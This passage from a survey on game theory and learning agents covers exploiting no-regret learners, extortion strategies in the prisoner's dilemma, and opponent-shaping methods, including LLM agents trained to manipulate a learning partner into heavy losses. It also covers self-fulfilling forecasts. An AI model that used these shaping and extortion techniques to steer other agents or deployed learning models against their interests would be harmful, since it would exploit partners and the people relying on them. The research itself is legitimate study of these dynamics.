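Firm 1 understates its cost to its own program, which then produces more than is profitable at the rival's current output. The rival's program learns to cut back, and firm 1 earns the Stackelberg leader's profit. The false report has the same effect as the export subsidy of 3 per unit, but doesn't require a government. If both firms report strategically, both earn less than if they had told the truth, as the third row shows.

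Misreporting can also help both sides. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, one user has a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the other user does, and gets 2 a round when both report truthfully. By overstating how much it likes its other action, it can get nearly 3.5. If the second user then misreports as well, they get close to 3 and 4, which is better for both than the truthful result. A user with a dominant action has an incentive to misreport whenever the Stackelberg outcome differs from the equilibrium and the program accepts a wide enough range of reports.

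In a companion paper on auctions, bidders in a second-price auction gain by misreporting their values to their programs, even though honest bids are normally best in that format. In a first-price auction, where people normally bid less than their true value, bidders prefer to report the truth to their programs.

### Finding the best plan

A plan for the three-column game is easy to find by hand, but this is not true in general. The hardness result of Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis applies even to an optimizer that knows both agents' payoffs, the learner's exact rule and the length of the game. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no efficient method can always get within a certain fixed amount per round of the payoff from the best series of actions. Earlier proofs covered fictitious play and multiplicative weights, and the new one covers every deterministic mean-based learner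 for which γ shrinks fast enough. It also holds when the optimizer can randomise but is compared only with plans that don't.

The proof translates a puzzle known to be hard into a game. The puzzle is to pick as many points in a network as possible without picking two that are linked. In the game, the optimizer must spend rounds activating a point before it can collect rewards from it. If the optimizer activates two linked points, the learner shifts to an action that limits the reward. An optimizer that could plan well could therefore solve the puzzle. The number of actions in these games grows with the number of rounds, so the result does not rule out solving small games.

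Zero-sum games are much easier. In each round, the optimizer can play a best response to the learner's current probabilities, which earns at least the equilibrium payoff. No plan can beat the equilibrium payoff by more than the learner's regret, so this method is nearly optimal over a long game.

An optimizer can still gain a little within that margin. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) examines how much of the learner's regret an optimizer can turn into its own reward when the learner uses follow-the-regularized-leader, a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe two sources of surplus over T rounds. The optimizer gains a surplus of order 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the learner is still giving up bad actions. It can gain another surplus, of order ηT, by changing its play faster than the learner adapts, which works even in rock-paper-scissors.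 With a learning rate of 1/√T, each surplus is of order 1,000 over a million rounds, or about a thousandth of a point per round.

An optimizer that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to discover its Stackelberg strategy by experiment. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), this takes a manageable number of rounds against no-swap-regret learners, but against some mean-based learners the number can grow exponentially with the number of actions. The slow reactions that make a learner exploitable also make it hard to study, because its current action reveals little about its best response to the optimizer's current strategy.

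### People against learning programs

People can exploit a learning agent to some extent without calculating a plan. In *Rage against the machines*, Duersch, Kolb and colleagues had people play a duopoly game over the internet against a computer. Each person faced the same program for 40 rounds and knew it was a computer, but not how it worked. With some random noise, the program followed one of five rules: best response to the last round, fictitious play, reinforcement learning, trial and error, or imitation of whichever firm had earned more.

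In equilibrium, each firm would make 36 units. With linear demand and constant unit costs, a Stackelberg leader would make 54, its rival would cut back to 27, and the leader would earn 12.5% more than in equilibrium. Duersch and colleagues found that people often tried to influence the program for later gain, and that people could exploit every rule except imitation.

In the smaller duopoly, where the price is 12 minus total output and production is free, a person who always makes 6 units earns 18 a round from a best-response program. But a person can do better by flooding the market now and then. If the price can't fall below zero, the following four rounds can be repeated indefinitely:

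| Round | Person's output | Program's output | Price | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 20 |

In round 1, the person earns nothing but leads the program to infer that there is no room in the market. Over the four rounds, the person averages 19.

Imitation is a cruder rule, but it is harder to exploit. If the person makes 6 units while the program makes 4, the person earns 12 and the program 8. The program then copies the 6 units, and the price drops to zero. If the person then cuts output to 3 units, the program earns 18 and the person 9, so the program keeps making 6 and is now the Stackelberg leader, even though it forecasts nothing.

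### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, an optimizer gains nothing from leading a no-regret learner, which ends up defecting whatever the optimizer does. A partner that notices how its own cooperation is rewarded is easier to lead. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved in 2012 that an agent who looks only at the previous round can force a linear relationship, including an unequal one, between the two agents' long-run payoffs. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant, after a step in the proof.

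One such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, ½ after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. Call an agent's payoff minus 1 its surplus, since 1 is what mutual defection pays. This strategy makes its own average surplus three times the other agent's:

| Last round (extortioner, other) | Chance of cooperating next | Change from last round | Own surplus minus 3 × other's surplus |
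|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Cooperated, defected | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Defected, cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Defected, defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column is the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these differences must average zero, because the extortioner's frequency of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The last column is exactly 26 times the third in every row, so it must average zero too, whatever the other agent does.

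If the other agent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of rounds and defects in 4/11. The extortioner earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or 3.73 a round, and the cooperator earns 21/11, or 1.91. The cooperator would get only 1 by always defecting, so it should keep cooperating if it cares only about its own payoff.

The extortioner can't force anyone to accept an unequal split. Tit-for-tat ends up with the same average payoff as its partner. Their surpluses can be equal and also in a ratio of three to one only if both are zero, so both players earn 1. The same happens when two extortioners meet.

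### People against extortioners

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people accept extortion. Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer program, with the standard payoffs at 10 cents a point. They didn't know how long the game would last or that they were playing a computer.

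Two of the four programs were extortioners. The strong one enforced the three-to-one ratio above, and the mild one enforced a ratio of 1.5 to 1. The other two programs were generous. They applied the same ratios to shortfalls below the 30 cents that mutual cooperation paid, so the program bore the larger share of any loss. Against all four, the students would have earned the most by always cooperating.

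| Program | Program's earnings per round | Student's earnings implied by the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 19.2 cents | 13 cents |
| Mild extortion | 20.8 cents | 17 cents |
| Mild generosity | 23.5 cents | 26 cents |
| Strong generosity | 23.7 cents | 28 cents |

The students' take-home pay fits the first and last rows closely. Each extortioner earned more than its human partners but less than either generous program. The strong extortioner earned about half of the 37 cents it would have earned under full cooperation, because students cooperated with the extortioners in only 34% of rounds, compared with 68% with the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner did not cooperate at all.

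Cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a student 1.1 cents a round and cost the strong extortioner 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' refusal to cooperate as punishment, and more than half of the students said that equality had influenced their decisions. The students may also have needed more time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives, yet cooperation with them rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. But the generous programs started by cooperating, and the students were almost four times as likely to cooperate after their partner had cooperated.

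A later experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found the opposite in longer games where people knew they were playing a computer. After a period of learning, they cooperated with extortionate programs about as often as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortioners ended up earning more than mutual cooperation would have paid. Both explanations of the students' resistance fit this result, since the players had more time to learn and no human partner to punish.

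People also try extortion. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down.

Power over the partner changes this. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could have a partner replaced, and 13 of these 29 players became extortioners. They cooperated in 37% of rounds while their partners cooperated in 59%, and they earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for players with the same power who did not extort. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. Withholding cooperation, the punishment that worked for the students in Kiel and Hamburg, is much riskier against such a player because the partner may lose their place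 in the game.

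## Agents that influence how the others learn

An optimizer that exploits a learner plans around a learning rule it already knows. When both agents are learning, each one's actions affect what the other learns, and each can take this into account in its own learning. Shaping means choosing actions for their effect on what another agent learns. The literature usually calls it "opponent shaping", although the other agent may be a partner.

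### One learning step ahead

Research on shaping began with LOLA, a method from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, such as the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round. V₁ and V₂ are the agents' expected payoffs. A naive learner treats the other's strategy as fixed and changes its own in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. If agent 2 is a naive learner with step size η, its next change will be

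$$\Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

where the gradient ∇ lists how fast V₂ changes with each number in θ₂.

A LOLA agent evaluates its own payoff after that change. If the change is small,

$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)\approx V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)+(\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

Agent 1's strategy affects what pays for agent 2, so Δθ₂ depends on θ₁. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ therefore gives the naive learner's gradient plus an extra term. With a step size of δ for agent 1, the update is

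$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

The first factor in the extra term measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's strategy, and the second measures how agent 1 can alter the direction of agent 2's learning. Foerster and colleagues hold the first factor constant when they differentiate, which leaves out another term.

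In a single round of the standard prisoner's dilemma, the extra term discourages cooperation. An agent gains more from defecting when the other cooperates, so an agent that cooperates more often gives the other more reason to defect. Shaping can help in the repeated game because an agent can make its cooperation depend on what the other did in earlier rounds.

Suppose each agent has one probability of cooperating after the other cooperated and another after the other defected. All four probabilities are ½, the agents care about their long-run average payoffs, and η is 0.2. These are the rates at which agent 1 would change its two probabilities, before multiplying by δ:

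| Agent 1's chance of cooperating | Naive learner | Extra term | LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the other cooperated | −0.75 | +1.05 | +0.30 |
| After the other defected | −0.75 | −1.40 | −2.15 |

A naive learner lowers its probability of cooperating both after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects, because defection scores higher against an agent that doesn't react. The LOLA agent raises the first probability and lowers the second, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. By the time these probabilities are 75% and 25%, a naive partner's gradient has changed sign, so the partner starts to cooperate more in its own interest.

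### How LOLA agents played

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents' choices matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the match rate fell to 66% and their average payoff fell to −1.17.

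An agent gained by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever of the two rules its partner used. Its payoff rose from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA agent. An agent that went one level further, by assuming its partner used LOLA and trying to shape how that partner learned, did worse than LOLA against a LOLA agent, earning −1.17. This comparison covers only three related rules, and Foerster and colleagues warn that an adversary using a wider search might find a way to exploit LOLA.

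LOLA agents also played the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for every coin they pick up. If an agent takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. That share dropped to about 60% when the agents had to infer each other's strategies from their moves, so LOLA's success depended partly on direct access to the other agent's strategy.

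### When both agents shape

Each LOLA agent assumes that the other is a naive learner, so if both use LOLA, both are wrong. In the example above, each agent expects its partner to lower its two probabilities equally, but the partner raises one and lowers the other almost three times as fast as expected. A higher-order LOLA agent makes a similar mistake when paired with another of the same order, because it assumes that its partner reasons one step less than it does. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) cites earlier work showing that this inconsistency can lead to undesired outcomes.

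One remedy is to look for two update rules that each correctly predict the other. A successor called COLA does this by fitting a neural network to a consistency equation. However, COLA still needs the other agent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, according to *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

M-FOS, the method introduced in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treats the whole learning process as a larger game, or meta-game, in which each move is a strategy for one episode of the ordinary game. The state of the meta-game consists of all the agents' current strategies, and the reward is the agent's total reward from that episode. The other agent learns between episodes in its usual way. An ordinary reinforcement learner can then learn by trial and error how to influence many of the other agent's learning steps, without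 predicting its updates, whereas LOLA accounts for only one step. M-FOS also doesn't need second derivatives, which are noisy when an agent has to estimate them from play.

What the agent learns depends on its training partners. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS agents trained against naive learners commonly exploit them, while two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn reciprocity.

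M-FOS is hard to scale up because one part of the agent plays the game and another part controls the first part's strategy. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) replaces both with Shaper, a single recurrent network that chooses actions in the game and keeps its memory from one episode to the next. Shaper still requires one agent to learn slowly, over many episodes, while the other updates after each episode and does not try to shape its opponent's learning.

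### Returning a favour during training

Advantage alignment replaces LOLA's imagined learning step with a simpler calculation. An agent's advantage, A, is how much better a joint action turned out for it than its average result from the same situation. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, have agent 1 learn from a modified advantage:

$$A^{*}_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t.$$

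The sum measures how well agent 1 has done so far, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose βγ is 0.9 and an action has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. If agent 1's past advantages add up to 2, the action counts as −0.5 + 0.9 × 2 × 1, or 1.3, and agent 1 learns to take it more often. If they add up to −2, the action counts as −2.3, and agent 1 learns to avoid it. Agent 1 therefore helps agent 2 when the interaction has gone well for agent 1 and harms it when the interaction has gone badly.

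The derivation of advantage alignment assumes that the other agent tries to maximise its own payoff, and that it chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's expected value. Agent 1 can then influence the other agent by changing the expected values of that agent's actions. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's extra term also multiplies the two agents' advantages, at least for strategies with a certain mathematical structure, so the two methods work in much the same way. Advantage alignment requires less computation and can handle continuous actions. In a 16-round repeated prisoner's dilemma, it produced strategies close to tit-for-tat.

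The extra term is zero in any Nash equilibrium, so it does not move agents away from one they have already reached. This is reassuring if they are cooperating, but permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and the term does not move agents from there towards cooperation.

The agent also has to estimate how good each action is for the other agent, which requires knowing that agent's rewards. In a negotiation experiment, Duque and colleagues made both agents' private values public because advantage alignment would otherwise have had an unfair edge over ordinary learners.

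### Cooperation from varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that agents don't need special mechanisms to shape how others learn. They trained sequence models, which choose each action from the whole history of the game. Large language models are also sequence models, but the ones in this study were small recurrent networks with 128 hidden units.

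The agents played a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a partner with a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An agent could tell which kind of partner it had only from how the partner played.

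Weis and colleagues used two learning methods. In A2C, a standard actor-critic method, each agent learns to raise its own payoff and treats the others as part of the environment. In the other, which they call predictive policy improvement, each agent trains a network to predict observations, rewards and its own actions. The agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimate each action's value, shifts its choices towards the better actions, and then retrains the network on the resulting games. This method is a practical approximation of the agents that predict their own actions.

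Across ten random seeds, agents using either method learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues either removed the fixed partners or told the agents at the start of each game whether they faced another learner or a particular fixed strategy.

An agent that knows its partner's strategy from the first round can go straight to the right response. If it doesn't know, it has to work out during the game what kind of partner it has and adapt to it. This is in-context learning, which changes the agent's behaviour within a game without changing the network's parameters. Weis and colleagues argue that in-context learning leads to cooperation in three steps, and they tested each step separately:

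1. They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. Within a single game, it learned to identify its partner and settle on the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the first by taking advantage of its tendency to adapt.
3. They trained two such extortioners against each other. Each one's pressure led the other to cooperate more during the game, and training then reinforced the change in both.

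In the mixed group, every learning agent adapts quickly within a game, which makes it open to extortion, and its parameters change slowly over many games, which lets it learn to extort. An earlier paper by Meulemans and other researchers described the same mechanism, but with separate agents for the fast and slow roles.

In the third step, the agents can earn more than the payoff of mutual defection because they still adapt. Each agent's partner rewards it for cooperating more, so each has a reason to be the first to do so. Two agents with the fixed extortion strategies described earlier would earn only the mutual defection payoff.

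The evidence for this chain is stronger for the predictive agents than for the A2C agents. When two A2C extortioners trained against each other, they began to cooperate, but in some of the five seeds they later returned to defection. The A2C extortioner did better in the second step, however, earning about 1.25 a round, while the predictive extortioner earned about 0.9, less than the 1 it would have got from mutual cooperation. Weis and colleagues also removed the fixed partners from both the predictive agents' training and the 200,000 games used for pretraining, so either change could have caused these agents to defect.

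Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could make larger models cooperate, since these models already learn in context and train on very varied data. But Weis and colleagues tested only small networks playing one game in pairs.

### Language models that shape each other

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested shaping between language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Earlier methods don't transfer easily to these models because they rely on second derivatives, a two-part agent, or the separate memory of a recurrent network. ShapeLLM, the paper's adaptation of M-FOS and Shaper, puts the memory in the prompt. The prompt gives the shaper the last round's outcome and a running count of each outcome.

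Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and they chose actions by writing a single token. An episode lasted 20 rounds, and five episodes made up a trial. The naive learner updated its parameters after every episode to raise its payoff in that episode. The shaper updated only after the whole trial, so it could learn how its play in one episode affected the other's behaviour in the next. These are the average payoffs per round after training:

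| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a cooperative shaper | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In chicken, each agent does best by going straight while the other swerves, but both do very badly if neither swerves. Two naive learners always settled on one of the two unequal equilibria, and the shaper consistently reached the equilibrium that favoured it. In the stag hunt, 90% of naive pairs ended up hunting hares, while every pair with a shaper hunted the stag. For the last row, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that it preferred mutual cooperation, and its partner then cooperated too.

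The first row shows a more extreme outcome than extortion. A victim of extortion earns more by giving in than by resisting, but the shaper's partner here earned 0.10 and could have had at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper cut its own cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and then slowly stopped cooperating almost completely. The partner may have kept cooperating because by then it tried defection too rarely to learn that defecting would earn it more.

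The shaper got similar results against partners that started out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not have the same effect, so extra information alone does not explain the shaper's advantage. However, the final scores come from games played after training, when the partner could no longer learn from its losses. In matching pennies, for example, a partner that loses nearly every round could break even by choosing at random.

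Garcia Segura and colleagues used only this small model, and they point out that larger models might be harder to shape or better at shaping. Agents that can talk might also influence each other in ways a single token doesn't allow. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same tools for a different goal. It extends advantage alignment to language models to train agents that reach mutually beneficial outcomes without being open to exploitation.

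### Companies and investors

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies advantage alignment to InvestESG, a simulation of climate investment with five companies and three investors. Each company decides how much of its capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and each investor decides which companies to fund. Spending by one company lowers the risk of extreme heat, heavy rain and drought for all the companies.

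With the original settings, the simulation was not a social dilemma, and even investors who cared almost exclusively about environmental scores had little effect on the results. Duque and colleagues show that a dilemma arises only when spending on mitigation is moderately effective. If it is too ineffective, it isn't worth the money to anyone, and if it is effective enough, each company will pay for it out of self-interest. They created a dilemma by making mitigation 70 times as effective as it was originally.

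In this version, agents using advantage alignment ended up with the highest total wealth. They reached the same final climate risk as agents using PPO, a standard learning method, but spent less on mitigation. They spent when risk was rising and shared the cost, while the PPO agents spent too much and didn't coordinate. The PPO agents' overspending is odd, because selfish companies in this dilemma should spend too little, and it suggests that much of the gain from advantage alignment came from better timing.

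Training agents to maximise everyone's total reward, a seemingly more direct approach, failed with more than two companies and two investors. Duque and colleagues suspect that with more agents it becomes too hard to tell which agent's action helped. Advantage alignment kept working in tests with up to ten agents.

They attribute this success partly to influence and partly to a bias early in training. At that stage, an agent's estimates of its future payoffs lag behind its improving strategy, so its results tend to be better than expected. The sum of past advantages in the formula is then positive on average, and the agent gives weight to the others' gains as if they were partly its own. This bias fades as the estimates catch up, but by then it may have kept the agents out of a bad equilibrium.

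The comparison also favours coordination because, under advantage alignment, all companies shared one set of learned parameters and so did all investors, while each PPO agent had its own. Duque and colleagues chose the arrangement that performed better for each method, but real companies would not train a single strategy together.

### Punishing departures from a cooperative rule

An agent can also influence a learner without predicting its next update. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) models learners that regularly consider a small random change to their strategy. A selfish learner accepts the change if it raises its own payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2, only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation.

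The result was different when one of the two learners had different goals. This learner accepted changes to its strategy that raised the pair's total payoff if their payoffs were close, or that reduced the gap if their payoffs were far apart. Most pairs then learned to cooperate, even if both agents started by always defecting. The fair-minded learner began to cooperate occasionally, and gradually found strategies that rewarded the other for cooperating. The selfish learner then learned to cooperate because doing so raised its own payoff.

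McAvoy and colleagues also let agents replace their learning rules with more successful ones. Selfish learning survived if agents changed rules about as often as they changed strategies. When they changed rules much less often, other rules displaced selfish learning in many classical games.

Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, make the threat of punishment explicit. They consider two people who each choose a learning rule for the agent they deploy. A pair of learning rules is a learning equilibrium if neither person could gain by deploying a different rule. Their method, learning tit-for-tat, cooperates as long as the other agent appears to be learning to cooperate, and punishes it otherwise.

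The agent learns one strategy that maximises the sum of both payoffs and another that minimises the other agent's payoff. It also fits two models to the other agent's behaviour. The first represents an agent learning to maximise the same sum by a particular method, with some random exploration, and the second can fit any behaviour. If the first model fits the other agent's actions clearly worse than the second, the agent punishes it for one episode of 20 rounds. The agent can therefore overlook defections that a cooperative learner might make while exploring, whereas ordinary tit-for-tat would respond to every defection.

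Clifton and Riché tried the method against an exploiter that runs a copy of the same test and defects only when it expects to go unpunished. They used a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the LOLA experiments, and each match lasted 4,000 rounds. Two tolerant agents, which punished only on strong evidence, averaged −1.11 a round. Two stricter agents, which punished on weak evidence, did worse, at about −1.24, presumably because of false alarms. But against an exploiter that knew the threshold, the tolerant agent earned −1.41 and the exploiter −0.98. When the same exploiter played the stricter agent and misjudged its tolerance, the exploiter earned only −1.81. Over longer periods, all these pairs settled on mutual cooperation.

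When a learning tit-for-tat agent played against a naive selfish learner, both earned little, because the agent kept punishing and the learner did not start cooperating. Learning tit-for-tat is meant mainly to discourage people from deploying naive selfish learners, whereas a LOLA agent tries to lead such a learner towards cooperation step by step.

The method also requires the people deploying the agents to agree beforehand on a measure of total welfare and on similar learning methods, because a partner that pursues the same goal in an unexpected way could fail the test. Each agent must know the other's rewards, which gives people a reason to misrepresent their agents' rewards.

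### Shaping without access to the other agent

Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, removes the need to see the other agent's rewards or parameters after training. They train a network to produce the update rule instead of deriving it by hand. After each match, the network takes as input which situations came up, what both agents did and what its own agent earned, then adjusts its agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. The training rewards rules that earn a high payoff over a lifetime of up to 100 matches.

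In the first stage, the network trained against copies of itself 40% of the time, against naive learners another 40%, and against agents that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected the remaining 20%. Lee and colleagues then ran six rounds in which they trained agents to exploit the rule and retrained the rule with those exploiters among its partners. In tournaments covering the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, chicken, the stag hunt and the Coin Game, DUOS had the highest average score after they put the games on a common scale. Some of the methods it beat had access to their partners' strategies.

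DUOS also did best when playing against itself, but this is weaker evidence that self-interest leads to cooperation. When two copies trained together, each received credit for the average of both payoffs, so the training directly rewarded helping the other.

An agent can't protect itself from a method like this by keeping its parameters secret. Garcia Segura and colleagues raise the same concern about language models that keep learning from their interactions after deployment, since an exploiter could influence them without access to their training. The threat is probably greatest for a learner with a single regular partner. A learner that meets a hundred partners equally often gets only 1% of its experience from each, so a shaper would have to compete with the other 99.

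## Predictions and rules that change the behaviour they describe

An agent dealing with a large crowd can usually ignore what any one member does, but not how they all respond together. A published forecast or new rule reaches many people at once, and they may change their behaviour because of it.

### The El Farol bar

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, describes 100 people who decide separately each week whether to go to a bar. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. Their only information is the attendance in past weeks. The problem is named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe.

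If everyone believes a forecast that 40 people will go, all 100 go, and if everyone believes a forecast of 80, nobody goes. Any forecast they all share is therefore self-defeating, even with better data.

In Arthur's simulations, each person received a random handful of simple rules for forecasting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged 60. Although people kept changing rules, at any time about 60% of the rules in use predicted fewer than 60 people and 40% predicted more. If too many rules predicted a crowd, few people came, which made the rules with low forecasts more accurate and brought people back. This only works if the rules are varied enough, because if every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would come every week.

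The bar can be too crowded about half the time even when attendance averages 60. This would happen if each person went at random with a probability of 60%, although attendance would typically be within about 5 of 60.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested a small version of this problem on language models. In each round, three or four models each decided whether to request a unit of a resource when only one or two units were available. A model gained 1 point if it requested a unit and there were enough for every request, or if it made no request and there were too few. Otherwise it lost 1 point. Requests exceeded the supply in 72.5% of rounds with larger models and 53.8% with smaller ones, though the two sets of runs also differed in other ways. If each model had made requests at random, with a probability equal to the supply divided by the number of models,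 requests would have exceeded the supply in 26% of rounds with three models and one unit, and 31% with four models and two units.

Mori and Johnson explain the result by arguing that models which reason alike from the same history act alike. The scoring also matters, because a model earned as much for staying out of an overloaded round as for getting a unit. If all the models had played the same equilibrium mixed strategy for these payoffs, they would have overloaded the resource in 50% and 57% of rounds in the same two cases. The smaller models overloaded it at close to those rates, so only the larger models' result clearly needs a further explanation.

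### Forecasts that come true after publication

Morgenstern, who used the story of Holmes and Moriarty, argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people would react to them. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, the social scientist Herbert Simon replied that a forecaster could allow for the reaction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of their argument.

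Let x be a forecast between 0 and 1, and let R(x) be the outcome if the forecaster publishes x. The forecast comes true if

$$R(x)=x.$$

Outcomes also lie between 0 and 1, so R(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then R(x) − x must equal 0 for some x from 0 to 1.

Suppose a pollster expects a candidate to win 54% of the vote if no forecast is published. Some voters like to support the underdog, so every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% reduces the candidate's share by 0.6 points. Publishing 54% would therefore reduce the candidate's share to 51.6%, while a published forecast of 52.5% would be correct. If there were instead an equally strong bandwagon effect, with voters moving towards the leader, the correct forecast would be 60%. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues,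 in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that researchers disagree about how strong the two effects are.

At El Farol, the argument fails because attendance drops from 100 to 0 when the shared forecast passes 60. It holds if people have different limits on how big a crowd they will accept. For example, if those limits are spread evenly between 40 and 80, about 57 people go to the bar when the forecast is 57.

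A correct forecast may exist even if no one can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the function R, including how much people believe the forecast. If voters reacted only half as strongly to the poll, the correct forecast would be 53.1% instead of 52.5%. In his own model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. When enough of them prefer to do the opposite of the crowd, as in traffic, a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. When everyone follows the crowd, as in a bank run, the forecaster's credibility is decisive.

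Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a further limit when outcomes are uncertain. A statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

A theory can also become more accurate because people use it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research on the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for pricing options. Traders adopted the formula, and their behaviour then brought the market closer to it.

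### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas raised a similar problem for government policy. Economists were using past data to estimate how people would respond to new policies. But people had formed their expectations under the old policies, so the estimated relationships might no longer hold once the policy changed. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats this problem, known as the Lucas critique, as an instance of the difficulty that public forecasts face.

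Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. The government has aimed at 2% inflation for years, so people expect 2%. Inflation varies a little by chance, and the data show that an extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. The government then aims at 6% inflation to cut unemployment to 3%. This works until people come to expect 6%. Unemployment then returns to 5%, while inflation stays at 6%. The earlier data showed the effect of unexpected inflation, which a permanent policy cannot keep producing.

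### Models that change their own data

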